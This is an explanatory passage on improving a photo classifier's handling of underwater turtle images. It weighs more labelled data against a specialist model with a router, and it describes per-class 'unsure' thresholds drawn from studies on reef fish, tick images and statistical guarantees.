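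Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi estimate that species-level labelling covers 50 to 100 images an hour. If 40% of underwater photographs show turtles, finding 675 more turtle photographs means labelling about 1,700 images, which takes 17 to 34 hours. Adding new data and training a specialist model both require this work if the specialist trains on the same labels.

The specialist also takes more work to maintain each month, because its developers have to audit two models and a router, and retest the whole system whenever they change one part. If the router misdirects 1% of surface photographs, the specialist fixes 57 more errors a month than new data. If maintaining it takes ten extra hours a month, that is about six more errors fixed for each extra hour. A person could correct more errors per hour by checking labels directly. If a quarter of the underwater photographs labelled "ray" still show turtles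 after retraining, a person checking 50 to 100 of them an hour would correct 12 to 25 errors in that hour.

An error count also weights every error equally. If a missed turtle is $w$ times as bad as a surface error, new data is worth $800w$ and the specialist with 2% misrouting is worth $1{,}064w - 414$, so the specialist is better once $w$ exceeds about 1.6. A conservation project that uses the sightings might accept more surface errors in exchange for fewer missed turtles, while a service whose users mostly photograph dogs might not.

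### Answering "unsure"

A classifier can also return "unsure" instead of a label when its confidence is below a threshold. If "unsure" is a fifth as bad as a wrong label, the service should give a label only when the chance of it being right is above 80%. Confidence scores are rarely accurate enough to be used as that chance, so developers have to set the threshold using labelled photographs.

Villon, Mouillot and colleagues (2020), in *A new method to control error rates in automated species identification*, did this for 20 species of reef fish filmed around the island of Mayotte. Each species had its own threshold, which applied whenever the network predicted that species. The table gives average results for three goals:

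| Goal | Correct | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 78.0% | | 22.0% |
| Keep as many correct answers as possible | 78.0% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| At most 5% wrong for each species, where possible | 75.5% | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| As few wrong answers as possible | 68.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |

These thresholds were tuned and tested on the same images. When the thresholds were tuned on videos from other days and sites, the strictest goal still reduced wrong answers to 2.98%. Villon and colleagues suggest keeping as many correct answers as possible when watching for an invasive species, since experts can discard false alarms. The strictest goal suits a small survey with enough experts to identify the "unsure" images.

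The strictest thresholds ranged from 99.86 to 99.98 on a scale of 100, so many wrong answers had scores close to 100. A single round threshold such as 90 would have accepted them. *Identification of public submitted tick images* adapted the method to photographs sent in by the public, which are more like a photo service's uploads.

Giving a threshold a statistical guarantee requires more labels. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, used 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to find a threshold that kept the error rate among accepted images below 5%, with 95% confidence. The best rule accepted 84.82% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 2.05% of those. For one threshold chosen in advance, 59 accepted images with no errors would be enough to certify an error rate below 5%. Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, which raises the number to 171.

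This guarantee applies only to new images from the same source as the labelled ones, and only to the average over all classes. Underwater turtles make up 4% of the service's photographs, so the classifier could mislabel every one of them and still meet a 5% limit.

Abstaining also works less well as photographs become less like the training images. Rabanser and Papernot compared real classifiers with an ideal one that rejects all its mistakes before any correct answer. The gap between them widened with stronger corruption and on tissue slides from a new hospital, because the real classifiers became confidently wrong. Rescaling the confidence scores hardly helped, since it mostly kept the images in the same order of confidence. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks helped more because it changed that order.

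The turtle service therefore needs a separate threshold for underwater photographs that the classifier labels "ray", set using photographs from that group whose correct labels are known. A threshold tuned on all uploads would mostly reflect dogs and other surface animals.

### The turtle service's choice

The developers label more turtles in three rounds and retrain the general classifier, which reaches a recall of 0.80 underwater with no measurable loss on other classes. The specialist, trained on the same images, reaches 0.88. But the router misdirects 2% of surface photographs, mostly pictures of pools and beaches at dusk, so the developers leave the specialist out.

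The classifier still misses 800 of the 4,000 underwater turtles photographed each month. With a threshold for underwater "ray" labels, the service answers "unsure" on 500 of those 800 and asks the users for another picture, which leaves 300 labelled wrongly. It does the same for 400 rays that it would have labelled correctly.

The developers keep the specialist for later tests because the choice depends on the share of uploads taken underwater. If turtles remain 40% of the underwater photographs and the error rates do not change, the specialist becomes the better option once underwater photographs exceed about 15% of uploads. Photographs from a few more diving clubs could raise the share above that level.
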